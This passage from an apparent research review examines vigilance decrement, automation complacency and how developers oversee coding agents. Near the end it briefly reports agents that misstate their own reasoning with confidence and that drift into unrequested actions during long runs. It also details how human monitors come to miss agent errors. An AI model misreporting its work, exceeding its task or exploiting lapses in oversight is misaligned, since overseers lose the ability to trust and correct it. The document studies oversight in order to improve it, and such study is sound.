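In *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, Robison, Flores and Rudd used performance feedback to test depletion directly. Feedback might encourage people to use more of their resources, but it's hard to see how a score could replenish them. In the first experiment, 595 students watched characters flash on a screen for 40 milliseconds each and pressed a key for a 0 but not for a D or a backward D. The task lasted nine minutes and was split into five blocks. Everyone had a ten-second pause between blocks, but half the students also saw their accuracy score.

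Sensitivity (d′) fell by 0.60 standard deviations between the first and last blocks without feedback, but barely changed with it. Part of the difference arose because performance jumped after students saw their first score. From the second block onward, both groups declined, by 0.50 without feedback and 0.27 with it. In a second experiment, with 99 students and an 18-minute task, the feedback group also declined less.

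A third experiment, with 281 students at a more selective university, found no effect of feedback. The researchers then noticed that these students had scored much higher on reasoning tests, and that across the samples feedback helped lower-scoring students most. That analysis was exploratory, and the two groups of students may have differed in other ways.

The experiments on interest, reward and feedback make it hard to maintain that attention simply runs out at a rate set by the task. The evidence fits better with people redirecting their attention, though it doesn't clearly favor resource control over opportunity cost. Depletion might still explain the feedback results if performance falls only once resources drop below some threshold, and feedback keeps the amount people devote to the task above it. Resources might also recover during very short pauses, although both groups had the same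 pauses.

### Attempts to combine the accounts

One way to reconcile the accounts is to treat overload and underload as opposite ends of a scale. Chong and Baldwin distinguish *active fatigue*, which comes from prolonged mental work, from *passive fatigue*, which comes from having too little to do. On this view, performance should decline least under moderate demand. Hemmerich and colleagues cite an experiment in which performance declined under low and high mental load but not under an intermediate load. Later work has not always reproduced this result. The idea is also hard to test on a new task without a way to say in advance what counts as moderate.

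Another proposal connects arousal to the value of the task. Frontal brain regions that estimate costs and benefits send signals to the locus coeruleus. When the task seems worthwhile, the locus coeruleus responds strongly to relevant events and attention stays narrow. When the task loses value, background activity in the locus coeruleus changes, and the person's attention broadens as they look for something better to do. Low engagement would then result partly from the cost-benefit comparison that Kurzban and colleagues describe.

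A third explanation combines that comparison with a physical resource. Brain cells called astrocytes store glycogen, a form of sugar, and the brain might draw on this reserve only when the task seems worth the effort. A reward could then restore performance for a while, even after the reserve is partly depleted. Hemmerich and colleagues say researchers still need to show whether these stores play any causal role in the decline.

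Lupiáñez and colleagues expect progress to come from models that combine attentional control, motivation and mind-wandering. That seems right given the evidence, but a model with enough components can fit almost any result. The useful models will predict which component matters most in a particular task.

### Group averages and individual watchers

All of these theories are meant to explain a smooth decline that may not occur in any individual. Suppose ten people each catch 90% of signals until their attention suddenly drops, and 40% afterwards. If a different person's attention drops every three minutes, the group's average falls steadily from 90% to 40% over half an hour, even though nobody declined gradually. Hemmerich and colleagues note that the curves researchers fit to group data rarely fit individuals well.

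People also differ in how much their attention declines. In *Dopaminergic Polymorphisms Associated with Time-on-Task Declines and Fatigue*, 332 people did a 20-minute reaction-time test. On average, they responded 14.2% more slowly in the last four minutes than in the first four, but one person slowed by 101.4% and another sped up by 12.9%.

Chance can also make watchers seem to differ from one another, especially when signals are few. McGarry and colleagues had people watch a pressure gauge in ten-minute blocks. In the slower version, each block contained only 15 signals, so a watcher whose true hit rate fell from 80% to 70% would still have about a one-in-five chance of catching more signals in the later block. Chance is less likely to explain the extremes in the reaction-time test, because each person responded many times.

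On some tasks, nearly everyone declines. *The WACDT, a modern vigilance task for network defense* examined 25 people on a task modeled on monitoring computer networks for attacks, which is closer to reading an agent's log than most laboratory tasks. On the dynamic version, 24 of them got worse with time, while on the static version all but one improved. The decrement therefore appears in individuals and not just in group averages, but whether a person shows one can depend heavily on the task.

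Motivation and ability explain some of the differences in how well people watch. In Robison's experiments, students who said they were more motivated had higher sensitivity, with correlations between 0.24 and 0.43. Reasoning scores correlated more weakly with sensitivity, at 0.25 and 0.19. These correlations concern overall performance, so an employer can't use them to predict whose attention will fade fastest.

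### What the accounts imply for someone watching an agent's log

None of these experiments involved an AI agent, so applying them to the developer with the two-hour migration is inference.

If falling arousal is the main problem, a supervisor is most at risk when the agent spends ten minutes running tests and the log hardly changes. Standing up or having a coffee might help. If the main problem is that her mental resources run down, she is most at risk after long stretches of dense edits that she has to judge one by one. Caring about the result would not keep her attentive for long, and she would need real rest.

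Mindless responding applies most directly to permission prompts. A developer who approves 59 safe commands and should refuse the sixtieth is doing much the same task as someone who presses a key for every digit except 3. Out of habit, she could approve the dangerous command even if she is wide awake and looking at the screen.

According to resource-control theory, routine log entries are a problem because a supervisor can follow them with only part of her attention. She could think about another project for an hour, miss nothing, and feel that she was supervising well. If the agent then changes how the code handles midnight, she needs to compare that edit with one from half an hour earlier, but she has only enough attention left to read the line, not to see what is wrong with it.

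According to the opportunity-cost account, a supervisor's attention declines partly because she could be answering email or working on other projects. Each correct action makes the next one seem less worth checking, while the other work stays as valuable as before. She would probably watch more closely if the agent were about to change live customer data. A break would help her less if she came back to the same dull log and the same unanswered email.

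## Does the decline occur in real jobs?

Almost all the evidence on the vigilance decrement comes from experiments in which people, often students, watch artificial displays. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, found 608 studies of the subject in Medline, a medical research database, but only four were from real workplaces.

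### The case against laboratory watches

Researchers including Nachreiner, Mackie and Wiener asked in the 1970s and 1980s whether laboratory watches resemble work closely enough to predict how people do their jobs. There is good reason to doubt it, because detection falls most when signals are brief, rare, faint and simple, according to *The Watching*, a review by the American research organization MITRE. Mackworth's double jump fits that description, but many signals at work do not. Air traffic controllers and nuclear plant operators, for example, often have to make complex distinctions and then interpret what they have detected, according to *An Evaluation of the Effects of High Visual Taskload*, a report from the FAA, the US aviation regulator.

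Workers may also control what they look at. *Determining the Optimal Time on X-ray Analysis for Transportation Security Officers* (Speed, Silva and colleagues, 2015) contrasts inspection, where the searcher controls the scene, with traditional vigilance tasks, where the display changes regardless of what the watcher does.

The stakes are also higher for a radiologist, whose patient may die if a tumor is missed, than for a student who harms nobody by missing a double jump. Radiologists have shown something like a vigilance decrement when reading test sets of X-rays, but their performance in experiments is a poor guide to how they perform in the clinic.

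The decline still occurs when an experiment is made busier. *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* (Rann and Almor, 2025) reports on 123 people who looked for targets while steering in a driving simulator for about 12 minutes. Their performance fell, though the pattern depended on the measure and on how quickly the targets came. But this was still an experiment, and participants had nothing at stake if they missed a target.

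Hancock (2013), in *In Search of Vigilance*, goes further than the other critics and calls the decrement *iatrogenic*, a word for illness caused by medical treatment, because he thinks forcing people to monitor a display helps create the decrement. He would rather describe the usual curve as a growth in "invigilance" than as a loss of capacity.

The decline seems to occur in real jobs too. A 1944 Royal Air Force report described a decline among working radar operators, after 30 minutes for those searching for submarines and 45 minutes for those searching for aircraft. The evidence is weak, because the report gave few details of the method and didn't state the number of operators. Still, the problem was noticed in a job before psychologists reproduced it in a laboratory.

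An employer can force people to monitor a display just as an experimenter can. Hancock connects the decline to modern technical environments in general, and in *On The Nature Of Vigilance* (2017) he calls vigilance "alive and growing in importance" as automation spreads. If enforced monitoring causes the decline, as Hancock argues, it should appear in jobs that resemble a radar watch and be weak or absent where people decide for themselves what to look at and when to stop.

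### Mammograms read in reverse order

Breast screening is a good test of this prediction. In England, two specialists examine each woman's mammograms (breast X-rays), and each decides whether she should return for more tests. They read the images in batches. If detection falls during a batch, both readers will be at their worst for the women at the end. Having one reader start from the other end would give those women one fresh reader.

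Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, ran a year-long trial at 46 screening centers. It included 360 readers and 1,194,147 women, in batches with a median size of 35. For each batch, software chose at random whether the two readers would work in the same order or in opposite orders. Sometimes both readers worked backwards, so a reader with a reversed batch could not tell whether the other reader had the same order.

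The researchers expected, based on earlier records, that readers would find one extra cancer per 2,000 women, or 0.05 percentage points, if they worked in opposite orders. Readers detected cancer in 0.88% of women when they worked in opposite orders and 0.87% when they worked in the same order. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.02 to 0.04 percentage points, which excludes the expected gain.

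Reversing the order could fail even if attention did decline. At 30 of the centers, for example, the software did not hide the first reader's decision from the second reader. But the result was the same at the 16 centers where it did.

Individual readers in the study did not detect fewer cancers later in a batch. The odds of detecting a cancer were almost identical for the first and fortieth women, and the confidence interval makes a fall of more than about 7% unlikely. Reading forty cases takes 20 to 30 minutes, and in laboratory tasks most of the decline has usually occurred by then.

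Individual readers did ask a smaller share of women to return as a batch went on, from 6.4% at the first position to 4.6% at the fortieth. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so the finding needed confirmation.

### Up to 200 women without a break

A batch of 35 is short, and many readers go straight from one batch to the next. For the 2024 study, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues went back to the trial's data and joined consecutive batches into longer sessions. They counted a new session whenever a reader had entered no decision for at least 20 minutes. The data covered 1,069,566 women, in sessions of up to 200 women. A session of 200 would take most readers more than two hours. By then, the researchers knew which women had developed symptoms of cancer within three years of screening, so they could count probable misses.

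The recall rate again fell during a session, from 4.66% of women at the start to 3.69% at the hundredth woman and 3.24% at the two-hundredth. Readers also sped up, from an average of 74 seconds per woman to 55. Both changes occurred whether readers worked forwards or backwards through a batch, so easier cases at the end of the list cannot explain them.

The researchers found no significant change in cancer detection. With every five additional women, the odds of detecting a cancer were multiplied by 0.998 (confidence interval 0.994 to 1.0008). This small estimated change compounds to an 8% fall in the odds over 200 women. At the lower end of the interval, the fall would be about 20%.

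A Norwegian study of 148 radiologists and 610,104 women found that detection fell by a statistically significant 5% over the first 100 cases. The estimate from Taylor-Phillips and colleagues works out at a fall of about 4% over 100 women, although they present the Norwegian finding as a partial contrast with their own. The two studies may therefore have measured a similar small decline that was statistically significant only in Norway.

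A stricter criterion would produce a loss of about this size. English readers wrongly recalled 4.7% of women without cancer in the first 30 cases of a working day, and 3.5% from the 91st case onward. If a reader caught 80% of cancers at the start, and her false alarms fell by this much while her d′ stayed the same, her hit rate would fall to about 76% by the standard formulas.

Mammogram readers therefore seem to change in the same way as many laboratory watchers, by becoming less willing to report a signal. Early in a session they recall many women with only slight signs of cancer, so they can become stricter while missing few real cases and sparing healthy women unnecessary tests. In a program that screens two million women a year, the difference between the recall rates at the start and end of a long session would come to 28,400 recalls. People watching Mackworth's clock make few false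 alarms to begin with, so a stricter criterion makes them miss signals with little benefit in return.

AuntMinnie's *Batch reading of DBT exams leads to reader performance boost*, a report in the radiology trade press, describes a similar pattern with three-dimensional mammograms. Across 121,652 exams read by 15 radiologists, the false-positive rate fell from 15.5% at the first exam in a batch to 10.5% after three, with no significant change in the share of cancers detected. Tiredness is an unlikely cause after only three exams, and the researchers suggest that radiologists adapt to the images.

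Accuracy seems to fall over a whole working day. *Fatigue in radiology* describes a study of ten trainee radiologists on shifts of more than ten hours. Major discrepancies between their preliminary readings and the final ones occurred in 2% of cases in the last two hours of a shift, compared with 1% earlier. But exhaustion at the end of a long shift is different from a vigilance decrement.

### Airport X-ray screeners

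Baggage screeners have less control over their pace than mammogram readers, because passengers keep arriving. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, studied 41 screeners at an international airport for four months. The screeners worked in a room away from the checkpoint and had at most 20 seconds to judge each bag image.

The researchers randomly assigned screeners to two groups. One group, with 19 screeners in the final analysis, kept to sessions of about 20 minutes, the limit under European rules. The other 22 could continue for up to an hour but could stop earlier if they felt tired, and their sessions averaged 35 minutes. The screeners examined 436,512 images. The researchers measured detection with pictures of weapons and other threats that the airport's software inserts into some scans.

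Both groups caught about 86% of the planted threats. Within the longer sessions, the hit rate held steady when screeners had a low or average number of images per minute but declined when the number was high. Only about 15% of images came at that high pace, which helps explain why the two groups' overall rates were so similar.

Buser and colleagues followed up an airport study by Meuter and Lacherez, who had found the same pattern in sessions of up to 30 minutes. When screeners examined more than 5.4 images a minute, the share of threats they detected fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30, so the share they missed more than doubled. Detection did not decline at slower rates.

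Boredom does not easily explain this, since bored screeners should do worst when few bags come through. Simple exhaustion does not easily explain it either, because screeners got faster as the session went on and sent fewer bags for a manual search. Buser and colleagues suggest that busy screeners save effort by looking at each image more quickly, and so miss more threats.

The study has some weaknesses as a test of long watches. Screeners could stop when they were tired, so the longest sessions came disproportionately from people who felt able to continue. The study also measured load by the number of images a screener examined per minute, which depends partly on her own speed. A screener who rushed would have been recorded as having a high load even if the queue was short.

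Planted pictures may also be easier to catch than real weapons. In an undercover operation that Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite, American airport staff missed more than 70% of mock guns, knives and explosives. That operation differed from Buser's study in many ways, but a steady hit rate on planted images does not guarantee that screeners will detect other threats well.

### Air traffic controllers

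Air traffic control is often cited as a job that requires vigilance, but there is little evidence about whether controllers detect less as a shift goes on. Sebastiani, Di Flumeri and colleagues (2020), in *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment*, recorded the brain activity of professional controllers (14 according to the methods section, ten according to the abstract) in a realistic simulator. For 45 minutes, the controllers supervised traffic based on real flights at Munich airport. In one version, automation did nearly all the work, and they had to act only if aircraft came too close together.

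A vigilance index calculated from the brain recordings fell between the beginning and end of the watch. However, the researchers had trained the index to distinguish the first five minutes of a separate 15-minute run from the last five, assuming that the controllers were less vigilant at the end. The index might therefore respond to anything that changes as a person sits at a screen, whether or not it affects their work. The results don't show that controllers missed conflicts between aircraft or noticed them later.

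In an older laboratory study, researchers for the FAA compared air traffic controllers with people from outside the profession on a simulated radar task. The controllers found more targets and found them faster, but both groups slowed by a similar amount after 90 minutes.

In another experiment for the FAA, 48 men watched a simulated radar display with 4, 8 or 16 targets for two hours. Only the men with 16 targets became slower to detect signals. As at the airport, the decline appeared only when people had a lot to monitor. Most of the change came from an increase in very long delays, which suggests occasional lapses more than a general slowing.

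The evidence from radar operators at work is conflicting. The wartime report described a decline, but a later study of 16 operators found none when researchers mixed simulated aircraft into live traffic. That sample is too small to rule out a modest decline, and neither study shows whether controllers' vigilance declines.

### Rare targets are easy to miss from the start

A hit rate can be low without declining over time. Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that people searching images miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. This *low-prevalence effect*, unlike a vigilance decrement, does not depend on how long a person has been searching.

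Suppose two groups of screeners search bags for weapons. Half of the first group's bags contain one, but only one in a hundred of the second group's do. Over an hour, the first group's detection rate stays at 90% and the second's stays at 70%. The second group shows a low-prevalence effect but no vigilance decrement. To separate the two effects, researchers need to compare different levels of prevalence and record when each miss occurs.

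A model by Wolfe and his collaborators explains why rarity matters. In the model, a searcher picks a part of the image, decides whether it contains a target, and then decides whether to look elsewhere or stop. When targets are rare, her d′ stays the same, but she needs stronger evidence before she reports one, so she may dismiss a target she has looked at. She also stops searching sooner, so she may never look at the target.

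Taylor-Phillips and colleagues propose that mammogram readers make the same two adjustments as a session goes on, which would explain why they recall fewer women and spend less time on each mammogram. If so, rarity and time on the task can cause misses in the same way, but rarity lowers detection from the start, while time on the task lowers it further as the session continues.

In the mammography results, fewer than 1% of the women had a cancer that screening detected. Of the 10,807 cancers found at screening or in the following three years, 2,046 (19%) appeared only through symptoms. Some of these had probably grown since the screening, but readers had presumably missed others. Shorter sessions would do little to reduce misses that are about as common at the beginning of a session as at the end.

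### Jobs with and without a decline

The field studies support the critics' point that a large decline in the laboratory does not imply a large decline at work, but they don't show that people at work experience no decline.

| Job | Who sets the pace | How long the watcher can see the signal | Change in detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wartime radar | The display | Briefly | Fell after 30 to 45 minutes |
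| Mammograms in England | The reader | Until she decides | No significant change over 200 women |
| Mammograms in Norway | The reader | Until she decides | Fell by 5% over 100 cases |
| Airport X-rays, low or average load | Partly the screener | Up to 20 seconds | No significant change over sessions of up to an hour |
| Airport X-rays, high load | Partly the screener | Up to 20 seconds | Fell during the session |

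Detection tends to decline when signals are brief, the watcher doesn't control the pace, and the load is heavy. It declines less when the signal stays in view and people can take as long as they need and choose when to rest. This broadly fits Hancock's emphasis on enforced monitoring.

These features tend to occur together, which makes it harder to tell which matters most. Mammogram readers control their pace, but they are also highly trained, look at still images and care about the result. The evidence is strongest for load, because researchers compared different loads within the same job and found a similar pattern in two sets of airport data and in the radar experiment. However, nobody assigned the airport screeners to heavy or light loads at random.

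Training alone doesn't seem to prevent the decline, since the controllers slowed on the simulated radar. Rare targets don't guarantee a decline. Cancer is about as rare in breast screening as double jumps were on Mackworth's clock, yet detection fell far less in screening.

If the same pattern holds for the developer with the two-hour migration, her ability to spot errors should decline less when she reviews the finished code, which resembles reading mammograms, than when she watches the agent work at its own pace.

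## What happens when people monitor automation that rarely fails?

Mackworth's watchers had to find every signal themselves. Someone supervising automation watches a machine do most of the work and is there to catch its mistakes. Pilots do this with autopilots, and the developer with the two-hour migration does it with her agent.

As automation improves, it leaves fewer faults for the operator to catch. Suppose an engine develops 96 small faults an hour and software corrects 87.5% of them, leaving 12 for the operator. If the software corrected 99%, she would have about one an hour, and at 99.9% about one every ten hours. At that rate, the low-prevalence effect alone would make failures easy to miss.

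Automation also gives the operator reasons to look away that a clock doesn't. Each fault the software corrects is evidence that it will correct the next one. She usually has other work too, since people often automate a task to free someone for other work. If she does notice a failure, she may have to take over a job she hasn't been doing.

Psychologists disagree about how much improving the design could help. *Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber and colleagues, 2019) contrasts Hancock's account, in which better displays might help, with that of Joel Warm and his colleagues. Warm's group argued that however good the display is, automation makes a decrement more likely because it keeps moving people from controlling systems to supervising them.

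### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. She observed that designers often automate a task because they consider people unreliable, but they can't automate all of it. The operator is left with the rest, usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

Bainbridge thought people were badly suited both to monitoring automation and to taking over when it fails. Research in Mackworth's tradition had shown that even motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for much more than half an hour when little happens on it. An alarm could alert them to problems, but somebody would still have to notice if the alarm stopped working. Taking over is hard because manual skills fade without practice, and machines tend to fail in unusual situations that require more skill than normal.

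She also saw that a machine's decisions are hard to check. An employer installs the machine because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to judge whether it is doing the job properly. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, or decides faster, the operator can't follow each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the outcome looks acceptable.

Researchers now call one part of this the *out-of-the-loop problem*. When a person supervising a process has to step in, she often controls it worse than someone who was controlling it all along. She may be out of practice or not know what state the process is in. Casner and Schooler's *Thoughts in flight* (2014) describes experiments in which pilots using a lot of automation couldn't answer basic questions about their situation or didn't know where they were. The out-of-the-loop problem can occur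 without any vigilance decrement, because an operator may notice a failure at once and still handle it badly.

### Steady reliability and missed failures

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments, with 40 people on a flight simulation, that tested whether a machine's track record affects how well people monitor it. A technical report, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), gives more detail on what appears to be the first experiment.

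In that experiment, 24 adults had three tasks on one screen. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centered, and they pumped fuel between tanks to hold it at a set level. Software handled the third task, watching four gauges for a pointer that had shifted from the middle. Each ten-minute block contained 16 of these faults, at unpredictable times. When the software detected one, a red light came on and the software corrected the fault within four seconds. When the software missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key before the fault disappeared.

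For one group, the software was equally reliable in every block. It caught 14 of the 16 faults (87.5%) for half of these people and nine (56.25%) for the other half. For the second group, the software alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. On average, it therefore missed the same number of faults in both groups, and the groups differed only in how consistent the software was.

Everyone completed four half-hour sessions. The groups did not differ significantly in the first block. From the second block onward, the people whose software varied in reliability caught significantly more of the faults that the software missed, and their lead grew. After the fourth block, they caught more than 80%, while the other group's detection stayed low. When the researchers switched the software off for the last 20 minutes, the group whose software had steady reliability improved but didn't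 catch up.

The two groups had done about equally well when they watched the gauges without software, so the difference came from working with the software. The researchers attributed it to *automation complacency*, in which people check an automated system less because it has been reliable. They drew on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people who repeatedly encounter a device in the same form make up their minds about it early and stop questioning it. People are less likely to do this with software that works well for ten minutes and badly for the next ten.

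The level of reliability made no significant difference within the steady group. The experiment therefore doesn't support the common claim, which Hart (2010) repeats in *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*, that people monitor automation worse the more reliable it is. It doesn't refute the claim either, because each reliability level had only about six people, assuming equal groups, and even the better software was far less reliable than an autopilot.

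In the second experiment, monitoring was the only task. People detected failures very efficiently, and it no longer mattered whether reliability was steady or varied. This kind of complacency seems to depend on having something else to do. A developer who only reads the agent's log is in roughly the same position, while one who answers email between glances at the log is closer to the participants who also had a joystick task.

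Even imperfect monitoring can matter a lot to the combined result. If the software corrects a share r of faults and the person catches a share h of the rest, together they handle

r + (1 − r)h

The varying software corrected 72% of faults on average. If a person caught 80% of the rest, the two together would handle about 94%. With software that steadily corrected 87.5%, the person would have to catch 55% of the rest to match that. If the software's reliability made the person stop looking, the total would be only 87.5%.

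In the 1990s, Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka described a related problem called *automation bias*, the tendency to use a machine's output in place of one's own judgment. It can lead a person to fail to act because the machine gave no warning (an error of omission), or to follow its bad advice even though better evidence is available (an error of commission). A complacent developer doesn't open the test output, while one with automation bias may have it open, with a failure in it, and still accept the agent's statement that all tests passed.

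### Watching for a single failure

Real systems fail much less often than twice every ten minutes. In 1996, Molloy and Parasuraman tested people in a half-hour session with a single failure, either early or late. Fewer people noticed the failure when it came late.

This resembles a vigilance decrement, but by the end of the session people had both been watching for longer and seen the automation work without a fault for longer. Tired attention and growing trust would each make people miss more late failures, so the comparison can't separate them. Each person also produces only one hit or miss per session, which is too little to show whether any individual's attention declined.

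### Airline pilots who watch another pilot fly

In 1972, the crew of an Eastern Air Lines jet was trying to find out why a landing-gear light had not come on, and nobody noticed the aircraft slowly descending into the Florida Everglades. The light's bulb had burned out. *Vigilance impossible* (Casner and Schooler, 2015) recounts that airlines responded by giving one of the two pilots the main job of monitoring. Monitoring failures continued. In 2013, an airliner crashed at San Francisco after its speed fell too low during the approach. None of the four pilots in the cockpit noticed the speed on an instrument directly in front of them.

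Casner and Schooler tested 16 working Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a full-motion simulator. While another pilot flew, each participant had to announce when the aircraft was reaching its assigned altitudes, a routine duty that airlines use to gauge how well a pilot monitors. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the participant whether they were thinking about the flight or something else.

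The pilots missed 35 of 142 callouts, or 25%, and only one pilot made all nine. But their performance did not decline significantly between the first and last callouts of a flight segment. The segments averaged 16.5 minutes, which is long enough for much of the usual laboratory decline to appear but too short to show much about a watch of several hours.

Interruptions explain many of the misses. Pilots made 82% of callouts when they were only monitoring, and 42% when they were also talking or operating equipment. These activities were mostly part of the job, such as answering air traffic control. They also kept pilots from staring at the instruments for long stretches, which may be one reason performance didn't decline.

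The pilots also reported unrelated thoughts 36% of the times the experimenter asked, and at least as often at the beginning of a segment as later. Casner and Schooler suggest that students in a laboratory have to learn how rarely they will be needed before their minds start to wander, whereas experienced pilots already know. If so, an experienced supervisor could be inattentive from the first minute.

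Responsibility for the flight also seems to affect how often people's minds wander. In some segments, the participants flew the aircraft themselves with the highest level of automation, so they mainly supervised the autopilot, as they did in the monitoring role. They had similar amounts of free time in both roles, but they reported unrelated thoughts 21% of the time when flying and 41% of the time when monitoring.

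### Drivers and drone operators

Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, found a clear vigilance decrement in people who spent 40 minutes in a simulated self-driving car, watching for hazards the car might not recognize. According to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018), they detected 30% fewer hazards at the end of the drive than at the beginning. They also reacted more slowly over time and described the monitoring as demanding and stressful. Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019) describes a follow-up in which drivers' monitoring again got worse with time.

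These drivers had a task close to Mackworth's, since they had nothing to do except look for hazards, which were on the road rather than in the car's behavior. Time on watch is therefore a likely cause, although the drivers may also have come to trust the car. In the second flight-simulation experiment, by contrast, people with nothing else to do monitored the gauges very well. But they watched for only half an hour at a time, and their signals were all alike and fairly frequent, which may have made the task easier to sustain.

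Operators of unmanned vehicles can go much longer with almost nothing to do. In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Mastracchio, Cummings and colleagues, 2013), people supervised several simulated vehicles for four hours. An automated planner scheduled the vehicles, sometimes imperfectly, and needed operator input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. In Hart's thesis, which appears to describe the same experiment, the mission was to search for targets, track them and destroy the hostile ones.

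The operators spent almost half of the four hours distracted, and they became less able to keep their attention on the task as the session went on. Their reaction times to system-generated events also generally decreased, which, taken literally, means they responded faster. Hart likewise found that low workload did not necessarily hurt performance. Operators tended to find things to do and stayed considerably busier than the mission required.

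Hart found that across the whole group, more directed attention predicted better performance, and the best operator paid attention most of the time. MIT News's conclusion that a little distraction improves performance goes further than these results. But four of the five best operators were distracted for more than a third of the session. One of them, who scored only 1% below the top score, checked the display periodically and gave it just enough attention to help the automation when necessary.

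His method suits jobs in which the operator can return in time to respond to events. It would work less well for a driver, who may have only seconds to react, or for a developer whose agent is about to run an irreversible command.

### When looking away is the best policy

The operator who did well while distracted supports an objection that the engineering psychologist Neville Moray developed in the early 2000s. Moray argued that missing a failure doesn't by itself prove complacency. If a machine rarely fails and an operator has other useful work, the best policy may be to check it only occasionally, and she will then miss some failures through bad luck. To prove complacency, researchers have to show that she checked less often than she should have.

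In the flight simulation, an uncorrected fault stayed on the gauges for ten seconds. A person who glanced at them every ten seconds would see every fault, while one who glanced every 20 seconds would see half, however alert she was. If the software missed two faults in ten minutes, glancing every ten seconds instead of every 20 would take 30 extra glances and catch one more fault on average. If the software corrected 99% of faults, catching one more would take 375 extra glances on average. Whether that is worth the effort depends on how much damage a missed fault does and what else she could do with the time.

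NASA's old definition of complacency for its incident reports already included Moray's point, because it required an "unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". The word "unjustified" is hard to apply to the participants in the flight simulation, who had some justification for looking away. The researchers told them that software would monitor the gauges and that they should concentrate on the other two tasks, though they also had to catch anything the software missed. In a companion experiment, handing one of the other tasks to software freed people to track the target more accurately.

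Two findings from Parasuraman and colleagues are harder to reconcile with sensible checking. People whose software had steady reliability missed more failures than the other group but did not do significantly better on the tracking or fuel tasks, where attention saved from monitoring should have helped if they used it well. People whose software missed seven faults in every block had much more to gain from each glance than people whose software missed two, but they did not monitor significantly better. The groups were small, so these results count against Moray's explanation but don't rule it out.

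The pilots showed both kinds of behavior. During an approach, there were pauses when no altitude callout was due, and 84% of the pilots' unrelated thoughts occurred then. Mind wandering there went with good performance, as Moray would expect. An arrival had few pauses, but pilots' minds still wandered. They made 68% of the callouts due shortly before an unrelated thought, compared with 91% of those due shortly before a thought about the flight. The 68% figure is based on only 22 callouts, but the pattern suggests that people let their minds wander at sensible times when the job allows it and don't always stop when it doesn't.

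To tell whether operators in a particular job are complacent, researchers would need to decide in advance how bad a missed failure is compared with a wasted check, and then work out how often an ideal operator would check. Eye tracking could show how often real operators check. Someone who checks as often as the ideal operator isn't complacent, even if she misses a failure between glances. Eye tracking would also reveal misses in which she looks straight at the fault but doesn't take it in, which checking more often would not fix.

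### Time on the watch or trust in the machine

A vigilance decrement should depend on how long a person has been watching, while complacency should depend on what the machine has done during that time. Watching time and the machine's track record usually grow together, and most of these studies varied only one of them or neither.

| Study | Change during the watch | Effect of the machine's reliability |
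|---|---|---|
| Flight simulation, three tasks | Detection stayed low with steady reliability and rose with varying reliability | Strong effect of consistency, none found for the average level |
| Flight simulation, gauges only | Detection stayed very good | None found |
| Single failure | Fewer people caught late failures | Inseparable from time |
| Airline pilots | No significant change over about 16 minutes | Not tested |
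| Automated car | 30% fewer hazards detected after 40 minutes | Not tested |
| Unmanned vehicles | Attention fell over four hours, but reactions did not slow | Not tested |

The best evidence for an effect of time comes from the automated car study, and for an effect of trust from the three-task flight simulation. Both groups in the simulation watched for the same length of time, so time alone can't explain why one did so much better. Breaks between sessions didn't close the gap either, although a rest restored the performance of Mackworth's watchers. Detection improved only after the software stopped working. Even that improvement is slightly ambiguous, because the person then had to detect all 16 faults per block, and it's easier to stay alert when signals are frequent.

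Changing who does the task might help with either problem. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, found that people monitored automation better when the system shifted work between person and machine, whether it followed a preset model or responded to the person's performance. But a period of manual control both interrupts the watch and gives the person a fresh look at how the gauges behave, so the result doesn't show why monitoring improved.

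A cleaner experiment would separate the effect of a long session from that of learned trust by giving some people a rest without changing the automation's record, and showing others a failure without giving them a rest. The distinction would matter most to the developer the next morning. A night's rest would restore her attention if only the length of the session had worn it down, but she would still check less if a month of good runs had taught her to trust the agent.

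## How do people supervise coding and browser agents in practice?

A supervisor can only get worse at spotting problems during a run if she was watching it to begin with. The evidence on whether people watch their agents comes mostly from interviews with developers and from AI companies' usage records. These capture what people remember doing and what they clicked, but not where they were looking, so researchers have to infer attention from how often people approve, interrupt or take over.

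### What experienced developers say they do

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, describe interviews that Microsoft researchers held with 17 developers in July and August 2025. All of the developers used coding agents for work at least once a week, and 12 used them daily. They described four kinds of oversight:

- setting limits before the agent starts, such as a list of things it may never delete
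- planning the work with the agent, often by splitting a large job into small ones
- monitoring the agent in real time
- reviewing the finished work

Real-time monitoring was rare. Most of the developers never looked at the agent's reasoning unless something prompted them to, and those who did look mostly skimmed.

The researchers suspect this was because the developers gave their agents small tasks. An agent finishes a small task quickly, so a glance at the screen or a look at the result may be enough. The researchers didn't test this explanation in the interviews. If it's right, the same developers might watch a job like the two-hour migration more closely, or split it into small tasks too.

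The developers also seem to have gained little from watching. One said the agent was wrong about its own reasons 10% of the time, and sounded so confident that the errors were hard to spot. Another found that correcting an agent midway didn't get it back on track, so they had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. Developers lose little by discovering a problem at the end if the task is short and they would have to restart it anyway.

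Some developers relied on rough cues, such as an unusually long run, instead of watching the log continuously. One had learned that after 30 minutes to an hour, an agent tends to start doing things nobody asked for. Developers can notice a cue like this by checking the clock occasionally.

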